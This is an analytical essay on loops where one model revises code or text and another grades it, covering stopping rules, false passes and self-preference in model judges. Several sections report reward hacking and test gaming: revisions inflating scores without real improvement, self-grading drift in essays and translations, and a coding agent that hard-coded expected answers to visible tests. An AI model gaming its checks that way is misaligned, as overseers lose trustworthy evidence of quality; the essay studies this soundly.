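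Generating more fresh drafts can also make the output less correct. On two of Kadam's models, best-of-n passed fewer hidden tests as it drew more samples. With more drafts, there are more chances that the top-ranked program will be tidy but won't work. For the connection pool, a developer would want to discard every draft that fails the tests before ranking the rest for readability.

### When to stop

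Most of a loop's gain comes early. In Arimbur's main experiments, the first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the total improvement. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, many programs stopped improving by the third or fourth iteration, and by the tenth the chance of a further improvement was below 10%. A fixed limit of two or three rounds is therefore a sensible default, but it doesn't adjust to the particular draft.

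*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared cleverer stopping rules on 60 questions from HotpotQA. A Writer answered from supplied passages, a Critic commented, and the Writer revised, for six rounds. Llama 3.1 8B was the Writer, the Critic and the grader. Shrivastava saved every draft and applied each stopping rule to the same set, so chance differences in the writing couldn't favour one rule over another.

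One rule stopped when the meaning of the answer settled down. The program turned each draft into a list of numbers, *e*, that represents its meaning, and calculated the distance between consecutive drafts:

*d*ₜ = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁)

A distance of zero means the two drafts have the same direction in this space, and so roughly the same meaning. The rule stopped the loop after two distances in a row below 0.06. The quality-gated rule combined this signal with the Critic's approval and a grade for every draft, and it also stopped the loop when the grade failed to rise. The grade, from 0 to 1, covered qualities such as faithfulness to the passages.

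| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Change in final grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first draft | 1 | −86% | +0.030 |
| After the third draft | 3 | −53% | +0.001 |
| When the meaning settles | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| When the Critic approves | 6 | 0% | 0 |
| Quality-gated | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |

The quality-gated rule stopped early but cost more than twice as much as running all six rounds, because every grade required extra model calls. It did not improve the final drafts, even though its grader had access to the correct answer, which a real loop would not have. Stopping when the Critic approved, the usual way to end a loop, saved no rounds.

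Stopping at the first draft took the least compute and scored best. Its lead of 0.030 could be chance, but Shrivastava could rule out a meaningful loss from stopping there. The answer to one yes-or-no question, whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, grew from 16 words to 162 in four rounds. HotpotQA suits short answers, so these results are weak evidence about a 200-line class, where revision can help in many more places. A stronger Critic might also have made better use of the later rounds.

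Shrivastava also looked back and picked the highest-graded draft for each question. These drafts scored 0.115 higher than the sixth-round drafts, which Shrivastava takes as a sign that finding the best round is the main unsolved problem. Rajasekaran's preference for middle versions of web pages suggests the same.

Some of that gap is probably due to noise in the grades. The highest of six noisy grades will tend to be high even if the drafts are equally good. If each grade had a typical random error of about 0.09, luck alone could account for the whole 0.115. Choosing a draft with one set of grades and measuring it with another would show how much of the gap is real. For the connection pool, a developer can save every draft, choose one using the loop's own tests, and then run different tests on it.

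## How a loop passes work that is not good enough

If the chosen draft fails those other tests, the loop has produced a false pass, meaning the evaluator accepted work below the quality target. This can happen by chance, since a longer loop gives a fallible evaluator more opportunities to make a mistake. It can also happen because the optimizer revises each draft to raise the evaluator's grade, and some changes do so without improving the work.

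### More evaluations, more chances for a mistake

Suppose the generator can't write a good connection pool, and the evaluator wrongly passes 10% of bad drafts. If the evaluator's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one pass in *n* evaluations is 1 − 0.9^*n*, by the same formula as for fresh drafts.

The chance of a false pass is 34% over four evaluations, the most that fast-agent allows by default, and 88% over 20.

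If the evaluator instead makes the same decision about every draft, the chance stays at 10% however long the loop runs. Real evaluators probably fall in between. Successive drafts have a lot in common, and in Verma's experiments many retries were nearly identical to the program that had just failed. Some wrong answers also convince almost any judge. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. This is only indirect evidence, because those were different judges reading the same answer, while a loop usually has one evaluator reading a series of drafts.

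### A loop that helps, and late passes that mean less

Most generators are better than the one in that example. Suppose the first draft has a 40% chance of being good, and the evaluator passes 80% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. After a rejection, the revision fixes 20% of the bad drafts and makes 10% of the good ones bad. The loop stops after four evaluations.

| Evaluation | Runs still going | Share of drafts that are good | Good passes, of all runs | False passes, of all runs | Share of passes that are good |
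|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 40% | 32.0% | 6.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 29% | 14.4% | 4.4% | 77% |
| 3 | 43.2% | 26% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 74% |
| 4 | 31.1% | 25% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 73% |

About 62% of runs end in a good pass, 16% in a false pass and 23% with no pass (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The loop helps, since a single draft would have been good only 40% of the time. But a pass in the fourth evaluation is weaker evidence of quality than a pass in the first. By the fourth, most of the good drafts have already passed, and revision doesn't fix enough of the bad ones to replace them.

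Revision does most of the work in this example. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes what happens when a model revises every answer, with no evaluator to stop it. If *m* is the chance of mending a bad answer and *s* the chance of spoiling a good one, accuracy approaches:

*m* / (*m* + *s*)

With the rates above, the limit is 67%, and three revisions would bring accuracy to 57.5%. The loop does a little better, since 63% of the drafts it returns are good if it returns the last draft whenever nothing passes. The evaluator helps more by identifying the runs that went badly, because 93% of the drafts still rejected at the end are bad.

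Fresh drafts would do better than revisions here. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a program that draws *N* independent drafts and picks at random among those the evaluator accepts, which succeeds exactly as often as stopping at the first accepted draft. Let *a* be the chance that a draft is both good and accepted, and *b* the chance that it is accepted at all. The chance of ending with a good draft is:

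(*a* / *b*) × (1 − (1 − *b*)^*N*)

With *a* = 0.32 and *b* = 0.38, four fresh drafts give a good pass in 72% of runs and a false pass in 13%. The first factor, 84%, is the highest good-pass rate that any number of fresh drafts can reach. To match fresh drafts, revision would have to fix about a third of bad drafts.

### Hard requests stay in the loop longest

These calculations treat all requests as equally hard, which makes late passes look more reliable than they are. In Iyengar's data, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average mathematics problem on 27% of attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

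Suppose half of the requests are easy, with an 80% chance that any draft is good, and the generator can never produce a good draft for the other half. The average chance of a good draft is still 40%, and the evaluator is the same as before. If the generator writes a fresh draft each time, 84% of first-round passes are good, just as in the table. The share then falls to 69%, 47% and 25% over the next three rounds, because the easy requests leave the loop quickly and most of those left are impossible.

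A developer who logs the round in which each draft passed could test a sample of first-round and last-round passes. If the late ones fail much more often, lowering the maximum number of rounds would remove many false passes while losing few good drafts.

The limit should be lower when a false pass does more harm. In the table, the fourth evaluation adds about 2.7 good passes for every false one, so even if the calls are free, it is worth running only when the harm from a false pass is less than about 2.7 times the benefit of a good one. That is probably true for the nightly script, but a web service that could charge customers twice might be better off stopping after the first evaluation.

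Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this trade-off in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). Models wrote up to 200 solutions to each of a set of short Python problems, and the first solution to pass the problem's standard tests was accepted. A much larger set of tests then checked whether it was correct. When the calculation included a penalty for accepting an incorrect solution, the best limit was often below ten attempts, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. For a weak model and a high penalty, the best limit was zero.

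Weaker models had more false passes among their accepted solutions. The falsely accepted programs were also worse at following the requested naming, commenting and length rules, so a bug that the tests miss may come with code that is harder to read.

A model that judges code by reading it can be far less reliable than those tests. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and then judged them without running them. For a single program, the judge's pass rate was 20 points higher than the true rate of 27%. When the judge could choose among all 16, it approved its choice for about 88% of the problems, but only 29% of the chosen programs worked, hardly more than for a single program. An 8-billion-parameter judge from the same family reduced this 59-point gap to 38 points.

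In that experiment, nobody revised a program and the judge gave no feedback. Drawing more drafts and keeping one the judge approved was enough to make most of its approvals wrong, even though the judge was only moderately lenient.

### When revisions aim at the grade

In the worked example, a bad draft has the same 10% chance of passing in every round. But a generator that reads the evaluator's comments may turn a bad draft into a more convincing bad draft. Suppose the evaluator passes 10% of bad drafts in the first round, then 20%, 30% and 40%, with every other number unchanged. The results after four evaluations would be:

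| | Constant 10% | Rising from 10% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Good pass | 62% | 59% |
| False pass | 16% | 30% |
| No pass | 23% | 11% |

The second loop passes 89% of its runs instead of 77%. A developer who watched only the pass rate would think it was the better loop, although it delivers nearly twice as many bad drafts.

This is called in-context reward hacking. The evaluator's score rises during the loop while quality by an outside measure stays flat or falls, and the model's weights don't change. The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, where training can push a model towards whatever earns a high score. The definition doesn't require a deliberate trick. If the evaluator always criticizes the connection pool's thin documentation, the generator can add comments each time asserting that the code is thread-safe. The grade may go up even though two threads can still take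 the same connection.

In-context reward hacking is different from ordinary leniency. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that an evaluator whose score is always too high by the same amount still ranks drafts correctly. Choosing the highest-scoring draft therefore does no harm. A loop that stops at a threshold score is more vulnerable, because the inflated scores would let mediocre first drafts pass, but revision wouldn't make the evaluator's error any larger.

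A developer can tell the two problems apart by comparing the evaluator's score with an outside measure on both the first and the last draft. A gap on the first draft suggests leniency, which a higher threshold may fix. If the gap grows by the last draft, that suggests the revisions are exploiting something in the evaluator.

Wahi describes a production system in which a program revised a prompt instead of a draft. After one change, the share of explanations that a model judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

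### Twenty-three essays

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tests most directly for this problem in an evaluator-optimizer loop. The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. The same model graded each essay from 1 to 10, suggested changes, and then rewrote it. The rubric covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, and included an overall score. Each run lasted five rounds.

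Three human raters with a background in the humanities graded each version using the same rubric. No rater saw two versions from the same run, so they couldn't give an essay credit just for having changed.

GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. During the loop, the model's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the model's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On the other three qualities, the human scores levelled off after one rewrite or got worse in the later rounds. This fits the distinction between checkable and vague criteria, since an evaluator can point to a missing comma more easily than to a lack of voice.

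GPT-4 also inflated its own essays' scores, but less severely. Human raters gave its later essays higher scores, so at least some of the reported improvement was real.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many previous rounds of the conversation the generator and the evaluator could see, testing all four combinations of one and three rounds. With GPT-3.5, the model's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and they diverged more with three than with one. When the roles saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant.

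One proposed explanation is that two copies of the same model, reading the same text, come to misinterpret the rubric in the same way. The generator then writes an essay that exploits the misreading, and the evaluator rewards it.

One of their own results is hard to reconcile with this. When the same model graded each essay on its own, without the earlier conversation, its grades stayed close to the human ones. If something in the rewritten essays had reliably inflated GPT-3.5's scores, it should have inflated these grades too. The conversation itself seems to have raised the scores. An evaluator whose context includes its own advice and a new draft that follows it may give the draft credit for following the advice. The label "refined revision" had a similar effect on one of the code judges that Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard tested.

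That can't be the whole explanation either. When the evaluator saw three earlier rounds and the generator saw only one, the evaluator's scores didn't diverge significantly, even though it had plenty of history that could influence them. With just 23 essays per setting, chance may account for some of the differences between settings. The experiment also never paired two different models, so it can't show that using one model for both roles caused the problem.

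The results support grading in a fresh context, as Anthropic's outcomes service does. They don't guarantee that a fresh evaluator would stay accurate inside the loop, because the generator never received the isolated grader's scores or tried to raise them. A cautious developer could let one evaluator with the full history guide the revisions, then have a separate call grade the final class from only the request and the code.

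### Ten rounds of translation

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found a similar drift in tasks with more objective answers. Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, then criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. Each model listed the errors in its translation and lost one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so a perfect translation scored 0 and the worst scored −25. Bias was the average difference between this score and the true one:

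bias = average of (model's own score − true score)

For most of the experiment, "true" quality meant the score from a program that compares a translation with a reference translation. GPT-4 and Gemini rated their translations as improving while that score stayed flat.

One graduate student also graded 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before and after the ten rounds. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. None of the models' translations had measurably improved.

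For example, one original sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are, but GPT-4 first wrote about four rats that had developed diabetes. In two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but it didn't correct either the rats or the diabetes. GPT-4 still raised its own grade from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human grade was −11 both before and after.

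The loop did make the translations more fluent and easier to understand, according to another automatic measure. That may be a benefit in some kinds of writing, but in a translation it can also make mistakes harder to notice.

The procedure kept a revision only when the model scored it higher than the previous version, so lucky grades probably contributed to the growing bias, as they may have in Shrivastava's experiment. Xu and colleagues also tested selection without revision by having models choose the best of several translations. LLaMA2-7B's bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate translation to 20.9 with 32.

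The results were much better when the feedback came from a program that could see the reference translation. The program marked the location, type and severity of each error without supplying the correction. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved with this feedback. A new connection pool has no reference version, so the closest substitute is an executable check.

### Do newer models still do this?

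The models in both experiments date from 2023 or early 2024. Stronger models seem to be less susceptible. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, and the bias of the largest LLaMA 2 model stopped growing after about five rounds of translation, while the bias of the two smaller ones kept growing. But no published study seems to have repeated the essay experiment with human raters on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

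The closest recent equivalent is *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), in which Qwen3.6-35B reviewed 984 scientific conference submissions and edited them in response to its own reviews, for ten rounds. In one version, where the editor could make only superficial changes, the overall score rose for 36% of papers and fell for 22%.

That looks like a loop gaming its evaluator, but the scores were also noisy. When the same model repeatedly reviewed unedited papers, 27% ended with a higher score and 28% with a lower one, so the cosmetic edits had a real but small effect. Allowing the editor to fabricate evidence worked no better, with 36% of scores rising and 28% falling. Even then, the editor rarely invented results and mostly expanded the description of the methods.

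No human reviewers graded the edited papers. Some of the edits clarified or reorganised the text and might have improved the papers, so the higher scores don't prove reward hacking. Each review was also written without access to the earlier reviews. If shared history causes much of the inflation, we would expect this design to produce a small effect. The effect could equally be small because the model is better than GPT-3.5.

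### Passing the tests without building the program

The evidence about recent models is stronger when the evaluator is a set of tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data format parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests as often as they liked, but these mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required.

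The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a pass rate 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on the method for choosing which drafts to revise. The gap was usually wider for larger programs. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with over 25,000. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some large tasks had small gaps.

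In the most extreme case that Zhao and colleagues describe, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a version that stored the expected answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of those tests but none of the hidden ones. The surrounding program discarded the genuine compiler because the later version had a higher score.

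Such blatant cheating was rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't use columns from two joined tables.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between results on visible and hidden tests reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that honestly tries to build a database and fails at the hardest part will also have a gap, as would a first draft written without any feedback. The gap's change over time is better evidence of reward hacking. It didn't disappear with more revision, and it grew in the later steps for several combinations of agent and search method.

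Earlier experiments in the same paper measured that growth more directly. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 spent 100 steps speeding up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself. A separate measurement showed whether it also sped up the training of a complete model. The difference between the success rates on these two measurements grew from 26.4 points at step 10 to 57.8 points at step 100.

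Here too, some of the gap has an innocent explanation. If a kernel takes up 1% of the total running time, doubling its speed would hardly change the total, and that would count as hacking in the study if the overall measurement showed no gain. But this doesn't explain why the gap more than doubled during the runs. In the other part of the study, which used contest problems from the benchmark by Imajuku and colleagues, 46.8% of runs improved on the visible test cases without improving on the full set.

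Asking the agents to look for reward hacking in their own work gave mixed results. With a review after every improvement, the hacking rate was 59.1% on the kernels, down from 78.5% without reviews, but 64.8% on the contest problems, up from 44.1%. Triggering reviews at random helped on the kernels with a 15% chance per step, but not with 10% or 20%. There is no obvious reason why only the middle value should work, so some of these differences may be noise.

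More visible tests didn't reliably solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. The extra tests helped only where the agents could build what the tests required.

Human supervision doesn't remove the gap if the tests all check the same kind of behavior. Zhao and colleagues also examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human guidance and with a respected collection of more than 900 test programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. In most of the failures, it compiled invalid programs that it should have rejected. Those 900 test programs had checked only that valid code worked. Similarly, a connection pool could pass a long list of tests on failures it should retry and still send a payment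 twice, if no test checked that it refuses to.

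## Whether a model favours its own work and that of its family

False passes may be more common when the same model writes and evaluates the code, as in some of the frameworks' examples. Several studies from 2026 tested whether models favour their own output, and the results range from a twentyfold effect to a slight bias against it.

### When a high grade is a bias

A model has a self-preference when it overrates its own work by more than it overrates other models' work. Suppose GPT-5 and a much weaker model each write a connection pool, and GPT-5 gives its own pool the higher grade. If that pool is better, the grade is correct and there is no bias. An evaluator that rates every GOOD pool EXCELLENT is lenient, but one that does this only for pools it wrote has a self-preference.

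If *excess* is the grade given minus the grade deserved, then:

self-preference = average excess for its own work − average excess for unrelated models' work

For family preference, the first term is the average excess for work by related models, such as other sizes or versions from the same developer. Xu and colleagues' bias score for translations has only the first term, so a model that overrated all translations would also score high on it.

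Using the formula requires knowing what grade the work deserves, and nobody knows that for a target like "excellent". Experiments therefore use tasks whose answers a program can check, or treat the opinions of people or other models as the correct grade. The clearest evidence is about correctness, but developers mostly need a model evaluator for qualities that a program can't check.

### Twenty times as many false passes

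Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models solve 177 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The same models then acted as judges. For each of 5,685 tests, a judge decided whether a given program would pass, and the real test results showed whether the judge was right.

The study looks only at tests that a program failed, and asks how often the judge marked them as passed. This adapts an approach by Chen and colleagues (2025), who counted only cases where a model's own output was objectively worse. A model therefore gets no penalty for correctly preferring its better work. The measure is a ratio:

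self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient towards both. The second share leaves out the judge's relatives, because a family preference would otherwise hide part of the self-preference. A similar ratio measures family preference, with the relatives' failures in the numerator.

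| Judge | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Self-preference ratio | Family ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
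| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 can be 97% accurate as a judge and still have a ratio of 20 because its own failures account for very few of its verdicts. It is a strong programmer, and its programs failed only 337 tests. As a judge, it wrongly passed 128 of those. Each judge gave nearly 70,000 verdicts, so even if GPT-5 had passed all 337, its accuracy would have dropped by only about 0.3 percentage points.

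The ratio is so high mainly because GPT-5 is very good at catching other models' failures. Claude Sonnet missed almost as large a share of its own failures, but it also missed a far larger share of other models' failures. Subtracting the two shares instead of dividing them gives a different ranking, with gaps of 36 percentage points for GPT-5, 20 for Llama Maverick, 17 for GPT-oss-120B and 13 for Claude Sonnet.

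A model with a ratio near 1 isn't necessarily a good evaluator either. Gemma passed about half of all failing programs, whoever wrote them. Qwen 3 235B rarely passed a failing program, but its low accuracy means it also rejected a lot of working code.

If GPT-5 both writes and evaluates the connection pool, the most important number is the 38%, which is the rate for one failed test. The LiveCodeBench problems have about 32 tests each, and an evaluator that requires a pass on every test will accept a bad program only if it misses all of that program's failures. A draft with one subtle fault is therefore much more likely to be accepted than a draft with ten obvious ones, and a loop that has already fixed the obvious faults will tend to produce drafts with only a subtle one.

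The effect was much smaller on IFEval, a set of 541 requests with checkable instructions such as "use no commas". The ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the 12 judges were clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, but it broke only 32 instructions, so the plausible range for its ratio is 0.48 to 2.53.

### Favouritism or a blind spot

A model that writes a faulty program may be unable to detect the fault later. If it assumes while writing that a list is never empty, it may assume the same while checking. This shared error would produce a high ratio even if the model did not favour its own work.

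The remedy depends on the cause. If a judge is lenient towards code because it recognises the style, changing the variable names and comments might help. No change of style would help if the judge makes the same error as the model that wrote the code, so the developer would then need an evaluator that doesn't make that error, or a test.

A simpler possibility is that strong models make subtler mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found good evidence for this. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs that the judges as a group found hard to assess, compared with 19% for the small model Gemma 3 4B.

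They controlled for difficulty on the coding problems in two main ways. First, they grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in four groups and zero in the easiest one, where it caught all of its own failures. GPT-oss-120B's results were less steady, with a ratio close to 1 in one group and above 8 in another.

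The second control compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own work as Claude Sonnet's, and 12.3 times as likely to wrongly pass its own work as Qwen 3 235B's. Each comparison covers only 200 to 250 tests, so the figures are very uncertain, but the lower ends of both ranges are above 3.

General difficulty therefore can't explain the whole effect. The second control also makes it less likely that GPT-5 misunderstood the problems, since it would have missed the rivals' failures too. But GPT-5 could still miss its own particular mistake. Two connection pools might fail the same test, one because it lends out dead connections and the other because it retries the wrong error. A model that wrote the second pool could notice the fault in the first but repeat the reasoning that led to its own.

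Some of the results are hard to explain as favouritism. GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, was more lenient towards GPT-5's failures than towards its own. A model that favoured its own work should do the reverse, but we would expect this result if GPT-5's faults were harder to spot.

Pombal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they formed a panel from the largest judge in each of the five families and let the majority decide. This panel was 4.2 times as likely to pass a GPT-5 failure as a failure by an unrelated model. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so whenever the panel passed a GPT-5 failure, at least two judges from other developers must have passed it too. For Gemma 3 27B and Llama Maverick, the panel's ratio was below 0.5. These ratios seem to depend largely on how visible each model's faults are.

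GPT-5 has a strong self-preference on this task by the definition above, which concerns the grades and not the reason for them. It is still unclear whether the grades reflect favouritism. A more decisive experiment would plant the same fault in programs by several models and check whether each judge missed it more often in programs it had written.

### Panels and longer reasoning

On the coding problems, the panel reduced the ratio for four of its five members, including from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5 and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet. Some reduction is expected because each judge's vote counts for only a fifth of the total. On IFEval, where the ratios were already low, no member's ratio clearly fell.

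Pombal and colleagues' analysis doesn't support their claim that panels help mainly because they include accurate judges. They predict the average of the members' individual ratios rather than the panel's own ratio. They also find that groups of more accurate judges have higher ratios, since GPT-5 is the most accurate judge and has the highest ratio.

A panel of five also needs five times as many evaluator calls.

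Longer reasoning did not lower the ratio. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet's ratio was 0.98 at its default setting and about 1.6 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. This increase may not mean that reasoning made the model more biased, because its accuracy also rose from 84% to about 92%. If a judge passes 40% of all failures, and reasoning cuts this to 15% for its own work and 10% for others' work, the ratio rises from 1 to 1.5 even though the judge has become much better at catching both. For GPT-5, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

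### Comparing judges on the same candidate

A study of family preference must account for some families writing better answers than others. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how much difference this can make. They used four families of freely downloadable models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 requests, a judge from each family compared all six pairings of the families' answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments in total. No judge compared answers it had written itself, so any effect is a family preference.

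The obvious method is to check whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than it supports other families' answers. It does, by 16.0 percentage points, while the Yi judge supports Yi's answers slightly less than the others. But all the judges thought highly of Qwen's answers and poorly of Yi's. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the candidate family fixed and compared the judges:

lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other three judges

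Support is the average share of comparisons that a family wins. A comparison counts as half a win if the judge picks a different winner when the order changes.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Lift (points) | Uncorrected difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
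| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

Qwen and Yi have the same lift, although they look very different in the last column. (Llama's lift is 3.4 rather than 3.3 because of rounding.) The average across the four families is 6.7 points.

The correction assumes that the other three judges assess the quality of the answers reasonably accurately. As a check, two people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. Adjusting for their verdicts left the family effect almost unchanged. However, the two people agreed on only 266 pairs, about two-thirds, so their verdicts are a fairly rough guide to quality.

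The judges were also very sensitive to order, picking a different winner in 55.4% of the pairs when the answers swapped places. The half-win rule keeps these reversals from counting as family preference, but it also hides any real preference in those pairs. Among the pairs with a steady verdict, the average lift was 21.1 points, but that isn't a better estimate because some judges contributed many more steady verdicts than others.

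These models are quite old, and the requests didn't include programming tasks with tests. The size of the effect depends on which judges are included. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift falls to 3.7 points. A loop's evaluator usually grades one draft at a time, which may produce less bias than a direct comparison. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference on IFEval when judges compared two answers than when they graded one.

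### Recognition and familiarity

Two papers from 2024 proposed explanations for self-preference that later studies have tested. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models with a stronger self-preference were also better at recognising their own output. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested that the cause is familiarity, which can be measured by perplexity, or how hard a text is for a model to predict. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge that favours predictable text will tend to favour its own.

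Pombal and colleagues tested recognition by asking nine of their judges whether they had written each output. On the coding problems, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. On IFEval, the ratios differed little, at 1.16 and 1.09.

The coding result fits the recognition account well, but it also fits a shared blind spot. A judge may attribute a program to itself because the program solves the problem as the judge would, and it is most likely to repeat its own mistake when judging such programs. GPT-5 wasn't among the nine judges, so this test can't explain the ratio of 20.

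The evidence on familiarity is mixed. Awuni and colleagues calculated how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. The judge's probability for a typical piece of text was about 50% when the answer came from its own family and 25% when it came from another. The odds of a judge supporting an answer were about 35% higher if the answer came from its own family. Adjusting for predictability lowered this to about 12%, a reduction of 61% on the scale their statistical model uses.

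This doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because something else, such as a shared idea of what a good answer looks like, could make an answer both more predictable to a judge and more attractive. Awuni and colleagues also point out that adding a variable to this kind of model can change its coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. An experiment that made answers more or less predictable without changing their quality would give a clearer result.

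On the coding problems, self-preference persisted when Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that were similarly familiar. Among the most predictable quarter of programs, the ratio was still 1.48. They could conclude little about less predictable programs because few of the judges' own programs were in those groups. The two studies' results may differ because familiarity affects which of two open-ended answers a judge prefers more than it affects whether the judge notices a bug.

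Length had a clearer relationship with the ratio for code. The ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs and 5.32 for the longest. Longer programs are probably harder to check. This could be a problem for loops, since repeated revision can make code many times longer, as it did in Javaji and colleagues' experiment.

### Small, absent and reversed effects

Self-preference isn't universal, and its direction can depend on the task. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, used large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to compare feedback written by smaller models from the same families. Like Awuni and colleagues' correction, their check for bias compares each judge with the others on the same family's output. Relative to the other judges, Gemma favoured its own family by 3.8 points and Llama by 2.6,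 but Qwen was 2.8 points harsher on its own.

That Qwen judge was Qwen 2.5 72B, the larger of the two Qwen models in Awuni and colleagues' study, where the lift in favour of its family was 7.6 points. Whether the model favours its family therefore seems to vary with the kind of text. The difference may also arise because some of the smaller models in the story experiment had extra training to write better feedback, which may have made them less like the rest of their family.

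Llama 4 Maverick also changed direction, from being more lenient towards its own work on the coding problems to being less lenient on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, where Pombal and colleagues found a ratio of 0.71. Claude Haiku 4.5's ratio on HealthBench was 0.90, but it rose to 1.13 when the comparison included only models of similar quality, so the direction of a small effect can depend on the comparison group. GPT-5 overrated its own work in both comparisons. HealthBench has no answer key, so the study treated the majority verdict of five other judges as the truth when assessing GPT-5.

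Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found similarly uneven results using human preferences in *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark of 2,205 comparisons in seven languages. They tested whether judges favoured related models' answers more than human annotators and unrelated judges did. Judges did so in nine of 12 combinations of a judge and a related model, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. But GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points and disfavoured those of GPT-4, an older model from the same developer, by 7.0. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly harsher on its own answers. Only one person labelled each comparison, so the human preferences are uncertain.

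Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) used newer judges in *CAREBench*, which tests how models respond to requests that could put children at risk. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded responses from several models, including their own. After allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses were unacceptable, the odds of rejection were about 30% lower when a response came from the judge's own family. For example, a response with a 30% chance of being rejected by an unrelated judge would have about a 23% chance of being rejected by a related one. This had little effect on how the models compared with each other.

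A bias of this size can be harmless in a benchmark if the gaps between models are large. It may matter more in a loop, since a small increase in score could push a borderline draft over the threshold.

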